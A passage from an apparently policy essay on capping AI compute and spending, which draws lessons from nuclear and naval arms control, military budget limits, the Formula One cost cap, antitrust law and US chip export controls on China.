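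The United States then restored its sanctions. IAEA inspectors found that Iran at first stayed within the limits but began to exceed them as the sanctions grew harsher. It passed the 300 kg limit in July 2019 and began enriching to 60% in 2021. In May 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had just over 400 kg of uranium at that level. Enriching uranium to 60% takes nearly all the work needed to reach weapons grade, and about 42 kg of it is enough for one bomb after a little more enrichment. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants.

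AI negotiators could set a cap in the same way, by first deciding how much time they would need to respond to a breach. MIRI's limit on unmonitored clusters, which leaves a margin of two years, works much like this. The uranium cap also suggests that counting machines is not enough, because work already done shortens the time to a breakout. In AI, the nearest equivalent to enriched uranium is a trained model. If a forbidden model took 10^27 FLOP to train, a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would need at least 116 days to train it from scratch. Starting from a model that had already used three quarters of that computation would cut the minimum to 29 days.

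Uranium is much easier to control than a trained model, however, because a government that sends uranium abroad no longer has it, while a developer that hands over a model may have kept a copy. A closer comparison is between AI chips and centrifuges. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that nearly all states have agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and thinks inspectors could check declared stocks of AI chips by similar methods.

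In the Iran nuclear deal, the United States lifted sanctions but accepted no limits on its own nuclear capacity. The deal therefore shows that a country may accept a cap in exchange for something else, but it is weak evidence about rivals that cap each other. It also shows that a cap can fail even when inspections work, because the party that isn't capped may leave the deal.

### Whether governments would have slowed down anyway

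Judging arms control involves a selection problem, because governments tend to sign limits when they already want to slow down. A slowdown after a signing therefore doesn't show that the limit caused it. Suppose a navy has been building ten ships a year, and its finance minister has already decided to pay for only four. If the government then signs a treaty that limits it to three, construction falls by seven ships a year, but the treaty accounts for only one of them.

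The Washington treaty fits this pattern. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan spent nearly a third of its national budget on the navy in 1921, and its chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, saw that limits could help Japan because they would also hold back the Americans. A U.S. Navy history notes that voters in Britain, France and Italy also disliked heavy military spending, and that their governments expected to gain from a conference. In 1927 Winston Churchill, then Britain's finance minister, argued that the real limits on navies were common sense and tight budgets.

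The number of scrapped ships may also exaggerate the treaty's effect because President Wilson had regarded America's huge building programme partly as something to trade away in negotiations with Britain. If a government builds ships for that purpose, a treaty that scraps them is reversing some of the building that the prospect of a treaty encouraged.

But the cruisers are evidence that the treaty did restrain the naval powers. If they had lost interest in competing, they would have had little reason to order so many of the largest ships that the treaty did not limit in number. Without the treaty, some of that money would probably have gone into battleships. The treaty also made restraint last longer than the mood that produced it, because a later government that wanted more battleships had to give two years' notice that it was withdrawing and take the blame for doing so.

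SALT I is weaker evidence that limits work. The United States had stopped adding land-based missiles in 1968, four years before it agreed to a freeze. The freeze may have restrained the Soviet Union, which was still building, but nobody knows how many more launchers it would have added without it.

Downs and colleagues compare nineteenth- and twentieth-century arms races to ask how well rivals can slow a race by restraining themselves without an agreement, responding to each other's restraint, or negotiating a treaty. Their examples are useful for studying how cooperation works, but they can't show how often it works because they leave out races that ended in war.

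It is difficult to decide which races count as successes, because a race can slow without a treaty and can resume after a treaty stops it. A list of eight races by the political scientist Samuel Huntington dates the one between Japan and the United States from 1916 to 1922 and the one between Britain and the United States from 1916 to 1930. Both end in the year of a naval treaty, but Japan and the United States were racing again by the late 1930s and at war in 1941. The list also includes Britain's naval race with Germany, which Huntington ends in 1912 although the two countries never agreed to limit their fleets.

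In 1996, Downs, Rocke and the political scientist Peter Barsoom argued that countries comply with most treaties because most treaties require little more than the countries would have done anyway. Members have more reason to cheat on a treaty that requires a real sacrifice, so it needs stronger enforcement. Perfect compliance with a loose cap on compute would therefore be weak evidence of how well parties would comply with a strict one.

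The Iran deal offers better evidence because one party removed the limit for its own reasons. Iran's stock of enriched uranium fell when the deal took effect, stayed low while both sides complied, and rose far above its old limit after the United States left. Iran had not lost interest in enrichment, so something in the deal had been holding it back, though sanctions relief may have done this rather than the caps themselves. The later rise may also overstate the deal's effect, since Iran probably enriched extra uranium to gain bargaining power.

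A cap on AI compute could easily run into the selection problem. By late 2026, most of the largest American spenders were spending more than their operations brought in. If investors forced them to cut back just as a cap began, chip purchases would fall with or without the cap. Measuring the cap's effect would require a record of developers' plans from before they heard of it. Once they knew, they would have reason to order more chips, either to beat the deadline or to have something to trade away.

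## Limits on money rather than machines

If investors can slow developers by withholding money, governments might do the same by capping it. A spending cap limits what a party may invest or spend on AI development, whether on chips, researchers, data or electricity. There are fewer ways around a spending cap than around a cap on chips, but money is easier to disguise than a data centre.

### What a spending cap would catch

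Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress depends on research labour and research compute, can illustrate the advantage. For example, a developer might have $10 billion a year for research and divide it between researchers and compute to make the fastest progress.

| Limit | Spent on researchers | Spent on research compute | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.5 billion | $4.5 billion | 100% |
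| Compute halved, savings spent on researchers | $7.75 billion | $2.25 billion | 88% |
| Whole budget halved | $2.75 billion | $2.25 billion | 50% |

Under the compute limit, the developer can avoid most of the slowdown by hiring more researchers, whereas under the spending limit it has to take the money for any extra researcher from its chip budget. The example somewhat overstates how much more the spending limit slows the developer, because skilled researchers are scarce and part of the extra $2.25 billion would only raise their pay.

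A spending cap might also relieve firms of the need to earn their money back quickly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales of AI models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software firms buy access to them. A typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and 96% within a year. Rivals' newer models took about four fifths of the lost share. The market was growing so quickly that the model's revenue hardly fell, but Zhang and colleagues calculate that a model has to earn its value in about four months. To repay a $1 billion training run, it would need to reach an annual sales rate of roughly $3 billion within a month of launch. A developer that has to recover its spending this quickly, and has leases to pay as well, can't easily hold back its next model.

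Zhang and colleagues find that the rate at which a model loses share is roughly proportional to how fast the frontier improves. Their formula implies that, at the recent rate of improvement, a model keeps about 6% of its share after a year. If a common cap halved that rate, the model would keep about 25%, so developers could take longer to recover their costs and would need revenue less urgently. But the cap would also make a breach more profitable, because a developer that broke it and pulled ahead would keep its new customers about twice as long.

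Under a cap, firms would still owe the money they had already committed. If the cap held back new models while payments on thirty-year leases came due, the next few years could be harder for them.

### What money can hide

A limit in dollars also weakens faster than a limit in FLOP. If training methods become three times as efficient each year and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year, a fixed budget provides about 15 times as much effective computation after two years, compared with nine times for a fixed number of FLOP. To hold capability constant, a regulator would have to cut the dollar limit by about three quarters every year.

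Much of the spending that a limit would cover has no clear price. Google designs its own AI chips and uses them in its own data centres, so its accountants can decide what Google DeepMind pays for the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic pay cloud companies, some of which are also their investors. A developer can pay researchers in shares, or have another company buy the training data. Governments could instead cap the money that developers raise from investors, which is easier to track, but Google can pay for its research with advertising revenue.

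The same budget also buys more research in some countries than in others. Suppose two countries each allow $5 billion a year, and researchers in one of them cost half as much. By Greenblatt's formula, that country would progress 46% faster than the other. If export controls made its chips 50% more expensive, it would still progress 22% faster. Negotiators could adjust the limits for prices, but they would first have to agree on what smuggled chips cost.

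A limit on research spending alone, such as the one Westover proposes, would spare ordinary users of AI. But the narrower the limit, the more its effect depends on how companies classify their expenses.

### Military budgets

Governments ran into most of these problems when they tried to limit military spending. The Disarmament Conference that opened in Geneva in February 1932 started from a draft treaty that would have capped each state's yearly military spending. Supporters hoped the cap would stop countries from moving the money they saved on one weapon to another, as the navies had done with cruisers.

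Budget experts designed a standard set of accounts for the conference, meant for comparing a state's spending with its own in earlier years. Comparing two countries was much harder, since a conscript army pays its soldiers far less than a volunteer one. Even comparisons over time were unreliable, because Britain left the gold standard in 1931 and the United States in 1933, and the value of a ceiling in pounds or dollars could change within months. Germany, which the Versailles treaty had largely disarmed, preferred direct limits on weapons, since a cap on yearly spending would leave its neighbours' arsenals untouched. China could make the same complaint about a cap on AI spending that left American data centres in place.

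The experts thought governments could publish their accounts in a common form, but the delegates never agreed on spending ceilings. Germany walked out in October 1933, and no limit took effect.

In 1973 the Soviet Union proposed at the United Nations that the five permanent members of the Security Council cut their military budgets by 10% and give part of the savings to poorer countries. None of the five made the cuts, partly because nobody could verify them. UN experts instead worked on a standard form for reporting military spending, divided into personnel, operations, procurement and research, and the General Assembly adopted it in 1980. Reporting is voluntary, and in most years fewer than half of UN members have filled in the form.

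Published figures can also be badly wrong. For years the Soviet Union reported a defence budget of around 20 billion roubles. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the true figure was 77 billion. The government could have cut the published budget by 10%, or about 2 billion roubles, and moved that spending into the 57 billion it didn't report.

### Formula One since 2021

Formula One is a more encouraging case, since its teams have had a common spending cap for several years. Before the cap, the richest teams spent several times as much as the poorest. Norton Rose Fulbright (2023) puts Mercedes' spending in 2019 at about $484 million and Williams' at $141 million. Mercedes won the championship and received $177 million in prize money, which helped it outspend the others again.

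Formula 1's governing body, the FIA, planned to cap each team's spending at $175 million but lowered the cap to $145 million when the pandemic cut the teams' income. Each team may divide the money as it likes, according to the FIA's *2021 Formula 1 Financial Regulations* (2020).

| Season | Basic cap | Result of the FIA's review |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $145 million | Red Bull overspent |
| 2022 | $140 million, plus 3.1% for inflation | All ten teams complied |
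| 2023 | $135 million, adjusted for inflation | All ten teams complied |
| 2024 | $135 million, adjusted for inflation | All within the limit; Aston Martin broke a procedural rule |

The levels and the results to 2023 come from Motor Sport's *What is Formula 1's cost cap?*, and the 2024 result from Formula One History's *F1 Cost Cap*. For 2026, when new technical rules arrived, the FIA raised the cap by $80 million to $215 million, as Barretto explains in *What is the F1 cost cap and why has it gone up?*

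The cap covers car parts, most staff, garage equipment and transport of the cars. It excludes drivers' salaries, the three best-paid employees, marketing, travel, property and legal costs, according to *F1 cost cap*. The exclusions fill about four pages of the FIA's *Financial Regulations (F1 Teams)* (2026). The FIA limits capital expenditure and engine development separately, according to F1Technical's *The evolution of Formula One’s Cost Cap*. Without those limits, a team could put its money into a new factory or a better engine.

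Some exclusions protect spending that nobody wants to discourage. GPFans reports in *FIA make HUGE statement on key F1 rule changes* that the FIA kept the cost of parental cover outside the cap after teams and staff raised concerns about employees' rights. If it counted, a team covering a colleague's maternity leave would have less to spend on its car. An AI spending cap could exempt safety research in the same way, if auditors could tell it from other research. Copying the exclusion for star employees would be a mistake, because developers could keep bidding for the most important researchers.

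The FIA has had to adjust for unequal prices even among ten teams in three European countries. Audi, which joined in 2026 with a base in Switzerland, gets a higher spending cap because salaries there are 35 to 45% higher than in Britain and Italy, according to RacingNews365.

Red Bull's breach of Formula 1's spending cap shows how a cap can fail over which costs count. The team reported costs of £114.3 million for 2021, below its limit of about £118 million. The FIA found another £5.6 million that Red Bull had wrongly left out or adjusted, which put it 1.6% over. The dispute was about ordinary costs such as catering and sick pay. The two sides settled in October 2022, ten months after Red Bull's Max Verstappen won the 2021 championship, and he kept the title. Red Bull paid a $7 million fine and lost 10% of its aerodynamic testing for a year, but still won 21 of the 22 races in 2023.

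A ten-month audit is acceptable in a sport, because there is another championship next year. It would be far too slow for AI developers if six weeks is already a substantial delay.

The teams' spending fell, but it is less clear that the racing became more equal. In their master's thesis, *The Impact of Financial Regulations on Competitive Balance*, Foghsgaard and Nymand examined competitive balance within races, within seasons and between seasons, using every race from 1998 to 2023, and found the cap's effect ambiguous. They had only three capped seasons to work with, and the FIA rewrote the technical rules in 2022, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. McLaren, not Red Bull, won the team championship in 2024, but one change of champion is weak evidence that the cap made the racing more equal.

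Formula One shows that a spending cap can hold when one body writes the rules, inspects every team's accounts and can bar cheats from racing. American regulators could have similar power over American developers, but nobody has it over both the United States and China. Formula One's governing body, the FIA, also limits wind-tunnel time and the computation that teams use to simulate airflow. A spending cap for AI would probably work best in the same way, as a supplement to limits on compute that stops companies from shifting the money they save on chips to other spending.

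### Charges, subsidies and tradable permits

A government could also change the price of compute and let developers decide how much to buy. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, raising the price doesn't always make developers safer. But a large enough compute subsidy for a single developer brings the model's probability of disaster close to zero. The favoured developer gets so far ahead that its rival can't compete, and it can spend its cheap compute on safety.

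A small subsidy can do harm, because the favoured developer may use it mainly to go faster. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the more cautious company reliably helps only when it is much more cautious than its competitors. If it is only somewhat more cautious, the subsidy often makes disaster more likely. The subsidy they study lowers the price of all compute, so their results don't cover a government paying for safety work alone.

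A large subsidy ends the race by choosing the winner. A government might be able to do that among its own companies, though the losing companies would fight it. Between countries, choosing the winner is close to the outcome that each side fears.

Taxes would have to be high to slow AI developers. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) mentions a proposed charge of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres, meant to reduce emissions. This would add about $640 a year to the cost of running an H100 continuously at 1.4 kilowatts. The chip costs about $30,000, so the charge would do little to deter a developer in a hurry.

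Bornstein and Bedi themselves favour tradable permits. Under such a scheme, a regulator issues a fixed number of allowances each year, and companies that need more must buy them from companies that need fewer. One way to hand them out is grandfathering, in which a company's allowance is

γ × its past use,

with γ somewhere between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.8, the developer with a million H100-equivalents would receive permits for 800,000. Whoever bought the most chips before the baseline year would get the most permits. The more common method, benchmarking, ties allowances to a company's output and a standard of efficiency. It leaves output itself uncapped, which means that total computation could keep growing.

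Bornstein and Bedi want their scheme to cut pollution and help universities and small firms compete, not to slow a race, and it would be poorly suited to slowing one. They prove that it reduces the computation used to run AI for customers, which most pacing proposals try to spare. They also hope it will push companies towards more efficient methods, as they think export controls did with DeepSeek. Those efficiency gains would be a drawback for anyone using a compute cap to hold capability down.

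Trading chip permits raises a problem that carbon markets don't have. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a regulator can let permits go to the highest bidder. In AI, the highest bidder may be the company most determined to race. If five developers had permits for 200,000 chips each and one of them bought half of everyone else's, it would have 600,000 and the others 100,000 each. The total would be unchanged, but the leader could do three times as much research as before. In some models of racing, this is an improvement because rivals who are far behind put less pressure on the leader, but in others it puts the leader on course for a decisive lead.

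### Whether developers already invest too little

A cap on investment would be a mistake if developers were already investing too little, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that they are. When a developer improves its model, part of its gain is business taken from rivals, which doesn't benefit society. Its customers also get more value from the improvement than they pay for. Competition produces too much investment if the first effect is larger and too little if the second is.

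With certain assumptions about demand and pricing, the comparison depends only on market shares:

business taken from rivals ÷ unpaid benefit to customers = (1 − s₀ − s)/(1 − s).

Here s is the developer's share and s₀ is the share of models outside the proprietary leaders, such as open models that anyone can run. In the latest data, s is 0.27 and s₀ is 0.19, so the ratio is 0.54/0.73, or 0.74. Because this is below 1, Zhang and colleagues conclude that investment is too low. Society gains 17% more from a small improvement than the developer does.

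The estimate holds rivals' strategies fixed, so it leaves out the chance that one developer's investment leads others to invest more. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues let developers react to one another in a simplified game, and still find that society would be best off if developers released models more often than they do, while a cartel would release them less often.

But "society" here means the developers and the firms that buy access to their models. The calculation leaves out accidents, misuse, cyberattacks, pollution and higher electricity bills. It also leaves out the value of the time that safety researchers gain from a slower pace, and a government's fear of a rival's lead. The ratio would be 0.74 however large or small these effects were.

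By this estimate, an improvement that earns a developer $1 billion is worth $1.17 billion to society, so if its expected harm to everyone else exceeded $170 million, developers would be investing too much rather than too little. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, an improvement would only have to raise the probability of one by two in a million. Gan's racing developers add far more danger than that. For anyone who thinks the danger is negligible, however, the estimate is a serious argument against any cap, because customers would lose benefits and get nothing in return.

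### Agreements among competitors

An agreement among companies to invest less could also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a joint pause in developing and releasing models could fall into that category.

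A joint spending cap would also create a legal risk. Companies that agree to limit what they pay for chips or researchers may be acting as a buyers' cartel, and American prosecutors treat some agreements to hold down wages as crimes.

Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. Felstead thinks that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, which fall mostly on people who are not customers. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the customers' losses.

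Formula One's teams could defend a shared spending cap by arguing that a league needs some common rules to exist. The Supreme Court accepted that reasoning in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a case about televised college football. It applied the rule of reason instead of treating the NCAA's restrictions as automatically illegal, though the NCAA still lost. AI developers can't make the same argument, because companies like Anthropic and OpenAI can sell models without agreeing on any common rules.

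The features that would make a pause work also make it riskier in court. A developer that slows down alone makes no agreement, so it faces little legal risk. If several developers promise to stop, notify each other, admit inspectors and punish defectors, their agreement is evidence against them. Felstead thinks an intermediate design would be easier to defend, in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor. Even then, one company's failed test would hold back another company's product.

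On 18 September 2026, before any slowdown had happened, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed the first lawsuit over one, suing the companies that make them on behalf of all paying users. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies agreed on 12 September to slow down, when the heads of the other three publicly welcomed an essay on pacing by Anthropic's Amodei. The subscribers argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for rules. Public replies to an essay are weak evidence of an agreement, but the suit shows that companies can be sued over very little coordination.

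In that essay, Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies didn't need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant an exemption, according to Huamani. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and the head of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the sincerity of firms that sought regulation and exemptions at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

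Their suspicion is reasonable, because the cartel in Zhang and colleagues' game also releases models less often, and does so for profit. An outsider who saw four companies cut their research budgets together could not easily tell which motive they had.

Most of the competition lawyers and economists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. They suggested business review letters as one option, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would reassure companies about federal prosecutors, but states and private plaintiffs could still sue, so it would not have stopped the subscribers from suing.

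Felstead argues that most of the problem would disappear if Congress required developers to stay below a limit, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. But Felstead sees no sign that such a law is close. A law would also have a practical advantage over an exemption, because it could set the cap and give a regulator the power to inspect companies' books. Under an exemption, companies would have to police their own agreement, which each would be tempted to break.

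## Unequal rivals: ratios, leads and one-sided limits

Congress could impose a cap on American companies even if some of them opposed it, but no authority can force one on the United States and China, so each government would have to prefer the cap to what it expects without one. When one side has several times as much compute as the other, any choice of limits also determines how far ahead the leader stays.

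### Ten units against two

Suppose a leader holds 10 units of compute and a laggard holds 2. They compete for a prize worth 100, and as in the earlier contest between equals, each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total compute. The leader therefore has an 83% chance of winning. The two could agree to cap each holding at 5 units, halve both holdings, or freeze both at their current levels.

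| Arrangement | Leader's units | Laggard's units | Leader's chance of winning | Value of the next unit to the leader | Value of the next unit to the laggard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cap, at first | 5 | 2 | 71% | 4.1 | 10.2 |
| Equal cap, once the laggard has caught up | 5 | 5 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Both cut by half | 5 | 1 | 83% | 2.8 | 13.9 |
| Freeze | 10 | 2 | 83% | 1.4 | 6.9 |

A leader that cares only about winning will refuse the equal cap, but it may accept the cap if racing without it is dangerous enough. Suppose development under the cap carries a 10% risk of a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing. Once the laggard has caught up, the leader can expect 90% of 50, or 45. It does better without the cap unless the uncapped race carries a risk above 46%. The laggard gains from the equal cap at any level of risk.

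An unequal cap is easier for the leader to accept than an equal one. If the leader may keep 5 units and the laggard 2, the leader should agree once the risk of the uncapped race passes 23%. The naval powers agreed to ratios like this in 1922, though Japan later left the agreement when it couldn't get equality.

Cutting both sides by half can put the laggard out of the race, even though it looks fair because it keeps the ratio between them the same. Suppose the leader has 10 units, the laggard has 2, and each needs 1 to keep its hospitals, banks and factories running. Before the cut, the leader has 9 units left for the race and the laggard has 1. Afterwards, the leader has 4 and the laggard has none. The laggard would probably refuse to sign unless the agreement exempted civilian use. If it signed without that exemption, it would have more reason to cheat than under any other arrangement in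 the table.

Each side's willingness to accept a freeze depends on what it expects to happen without one. If the leader's holdings would grow 2.5-fold a year and the laggard's 1.5-fold, the leader's chance of winning would reach 93% after two years, so freezing at 83% would leave the leader worse off. If the laggard's holdings would grow faster, a freeze would hurt the laggard instead. One side will therefore refuse when both share a forecast and care only about the odds. Both could sign if each feared falling behind, or if both valued the money a freeze would save and the safety it would bring.

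### Who would accept which limit

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so an equal ceiling at China's present level would require the United States to give up about six sevenths of its compute. Halving both countries' holdings would leave China with even less compute than it has now, for a population four times as large as that of the United States.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. If it keeps falling, a freeze would protect China. But Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share will rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031, in which case a freeze would hold China back.

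The starting figures differ partly because Epoch AI measures computing power while the forecast measures electricity. China's chips probably use more electricity for the same work. A ceiling in megawatts would therefore restrict China more than one in H100-equivalents, and negotiators would argue about the unit as well as the number.

Companies would divide in a similar way. Based on Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, an equal cap of 600,000 H100-equivalents would remove about two thirds of OpenAI's compute and almost none of xAI's. Limiting research to 15% of each company's compute would leave OpenAI with nearly three times as many research chips as xAI, so xAI would have reason to prefer the equal cap. A legislature can overrule the companies that lose out, but they can still lobby against the law.

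An equal cap would not constrain countries with little compute today, but a freeze would leave them permanently dependent on the United States and China. These countries matter to an agreement even if they never join the race, because companies can put data centres there. Europe 2031 projects that in 2031 Europe will hold about 5% of the world's compute and the other countries outside the United States and China about 11%, together slightly more than China's share. These countries would probably want a guaranteed supply of AI services in return for keeping unmonitored chips out.

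### Limits that one side imposes

So far, only the United States has tried to limit another state's compute. In October 2022 it began restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Nvidia then designed weaker chips for the Chinese market, and the US government banned some of those a year later. In December 2024 it also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the aim was always to hold back China's advanced AI rather than its semiconductor industry as such.

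These controls work somewhat like a stock cap, since they are meant to keep China's holdings small. But they don't cap the total China may own, and China neither agreed to them nor got anything in return.

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to extend the controls to the whole world. Its AI Diffusion Rule divided countries into three tiers, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* explains. Eighteen close partners could buy chips freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes faced an effective ban. Most countries fell in between, each with a basic import allowance of about 50,000 H100s through 2027. Large American cloud companies also had to keep at least half their computing capacity in the United States.

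For the middle tier, the rule came closest to the country caps that an international agreement might set. It also divided the European Union's single market by placing only some members in the top tier. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The caps never took effect, so they offer no evidence about whether countries would have kept to them. The protests do suggest that countries outside the race resent limits set by others.

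In April 2025 the American government banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made to comply with earlier rules, but later that year it approved sales of a version of the more powerful Hopper line. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the third quarter of its 2026 financial reporting and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

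In November 2026 the Commerce Department closed a large gap that had let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in other countries when they couldn't buy them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. It exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American, and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

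The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of the government's measure of chip performance, or roughly 760 H100s. At full speed, those chips would take about 15 days to perform 10^24 operations and about four years to perform 10^26. Morrison Foerster notes that the limit covers linked data centres as well as single ones. But a company might still rent smaller amounts at many unconnected sites.

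### How China responded

Chinese companies began by buying early. Western newspapers reported the planned restrictions on memory six months before they took effect, and Rhodium Group says this gave Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, ample time to stockpile. Companies would probably do the same before a cap that was negotiated in public.

The state has also paid for a domestic chip industry. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC can't buy the most advanced machines, so it makes chips by passing them through older machines several times. The usable share of Huawei's AI chips reportedly rose from 20% to 40% in about a year. Japan and the Netherlands limited sales of chipmaking machines but let their companies keep servicing the ones already in China. A one-sided limit therefore depends on the cooperation of countries that may not share its aim.

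Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. China's memory production is growing quickly, and Nvidia's advantage in usable memory may shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold over those two years. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computation as Huawei from each gigabyte by 2028, up from nearly three times in 2026. Chinese chips also have unreliable software. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, though Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that domestic chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them.

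Smuggling has offset part of the shortage. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs records can differ for innocent reasons, but the gap fits other evidence that hundreds of thousands of chips reached China illegally.

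Developers also learned to get more from limited compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to OpenAI's o1, released four months earlier. DeepSeek charged about 4% as much to use it, though that price does not measure training efficiency. DeepSeek had also published several methods that reduced the cost of training. Rhodium Group treats such methods as a complement to chips rather than a replacement, because developers with more chips can adopt them too. DeepSeek called the chip shortage a serious obstacle.

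### What the controls did to capability

Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones despite the gap in chips. In the spring of 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that China would match American models that year, while the United States kept its lead in compute. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the American lead at four to eight months.

That is less than the difference in compute alone would suggest. If methods improve threefold a year, a country with a seventh of the compute would need about 22 months to match what its rival can do today. This comparison is rough, because no developer uses a whole country's chips for one model, and Chinese developers may concentrate theirs on fewer projects. Chinese developers also copy, which they can do by reading published research, stealing unpublished methods, or training a model on the answers of a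 better one (distillation).

Supporters of the controls can reply that China would be even closer without them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. At about $30,000 a chip, the $2.4 billion of Hopper sales would be at most 80,000 chips.

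The controls have probably slowed China, since the chip shortage is real and Chinese developers complain of it. It is unclear by how much, because nobody can observe a China that had free access to chips, and a lack of money may also hold its developers back. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI.

### What the controls did to the pressure to race

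A limit on one side can make that side less capable but more eager to compete. In the example with 10 and 2 units, suppose the laggard would have held 6 units if the leader hadn't blocked its purchases. The laggard's next unit is worth 6.9 when it holds 2 units, compared with 3.9 if it held 6. The restriction also lowers the value of the leader's next unit from 2.3 to 1.4, which ought to make the leader relax a little.

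*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that the controls have intensified the race on both sides. American officials justified them by saying that whoever reached AGI first would gain a decisive advantage. Chinese officials heard this too, which gave them reason to fear an American lead. The essay warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips, if it believed American companies were close to AGI. It also blames the controls for preventing an international safety regime, and notes that China retaliated with restrictions on critical minerals.

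The other reading is that keeping China behind gives the United States time to be careful. A country with a two-year lead can do safety work that would use up a two-month lead. The controls may also give the United States more leverage in talks, because it could offer China more chips under a joint ceiling, much as other governments offered Iran sanctions relief.

For China, the record fits the critics' account better. Smugglers take legal risks and the state pays for inefficient factories because an extra chip is worth so much. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who say American pressure could speed the move to domestic chips. But China had been developing its own chips for years before the current AI boom, so the controls added to an existing programme. The warning about Taiwan is also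 hard to assess, because Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States, which gives it a reason to avoid a war there.

There is little sign that the controls made American companies slow down. Their capital spending nearly tripled in the two years to 2026. Perhaps it would have grown faster if China had had more chips, but these companies mostly compete with one another, and the controls don't reduce that competition.

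The controls have not stopped all cooperation either. In September 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes a friendly meeting that left the disputes over chips unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new restrictions to strain relations. The channel falls far short of a cap, but the claim that controls rule out any progress on safety now looks too strong.

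Export controls are better evidence of how developers would substitute for scarce compute under a mutual cap than of how much pressure they would feel to race. China's rivals kept building, so having fewer chips gave China no reassurance. Under a mutual cap, China would at least see the United States hold back too.

### Whether capping American companies would let China win

A cap in the United States alone would limit the leader instead of the laggard. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, has argued that a unilateral moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that the head of Alibaba had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

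The AI Futures Project thinks this overlooks how much of China's progress comes from America. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have weaker models to distil and fewer discoveries to steal. The Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely, although the American lead is only four to eight months.

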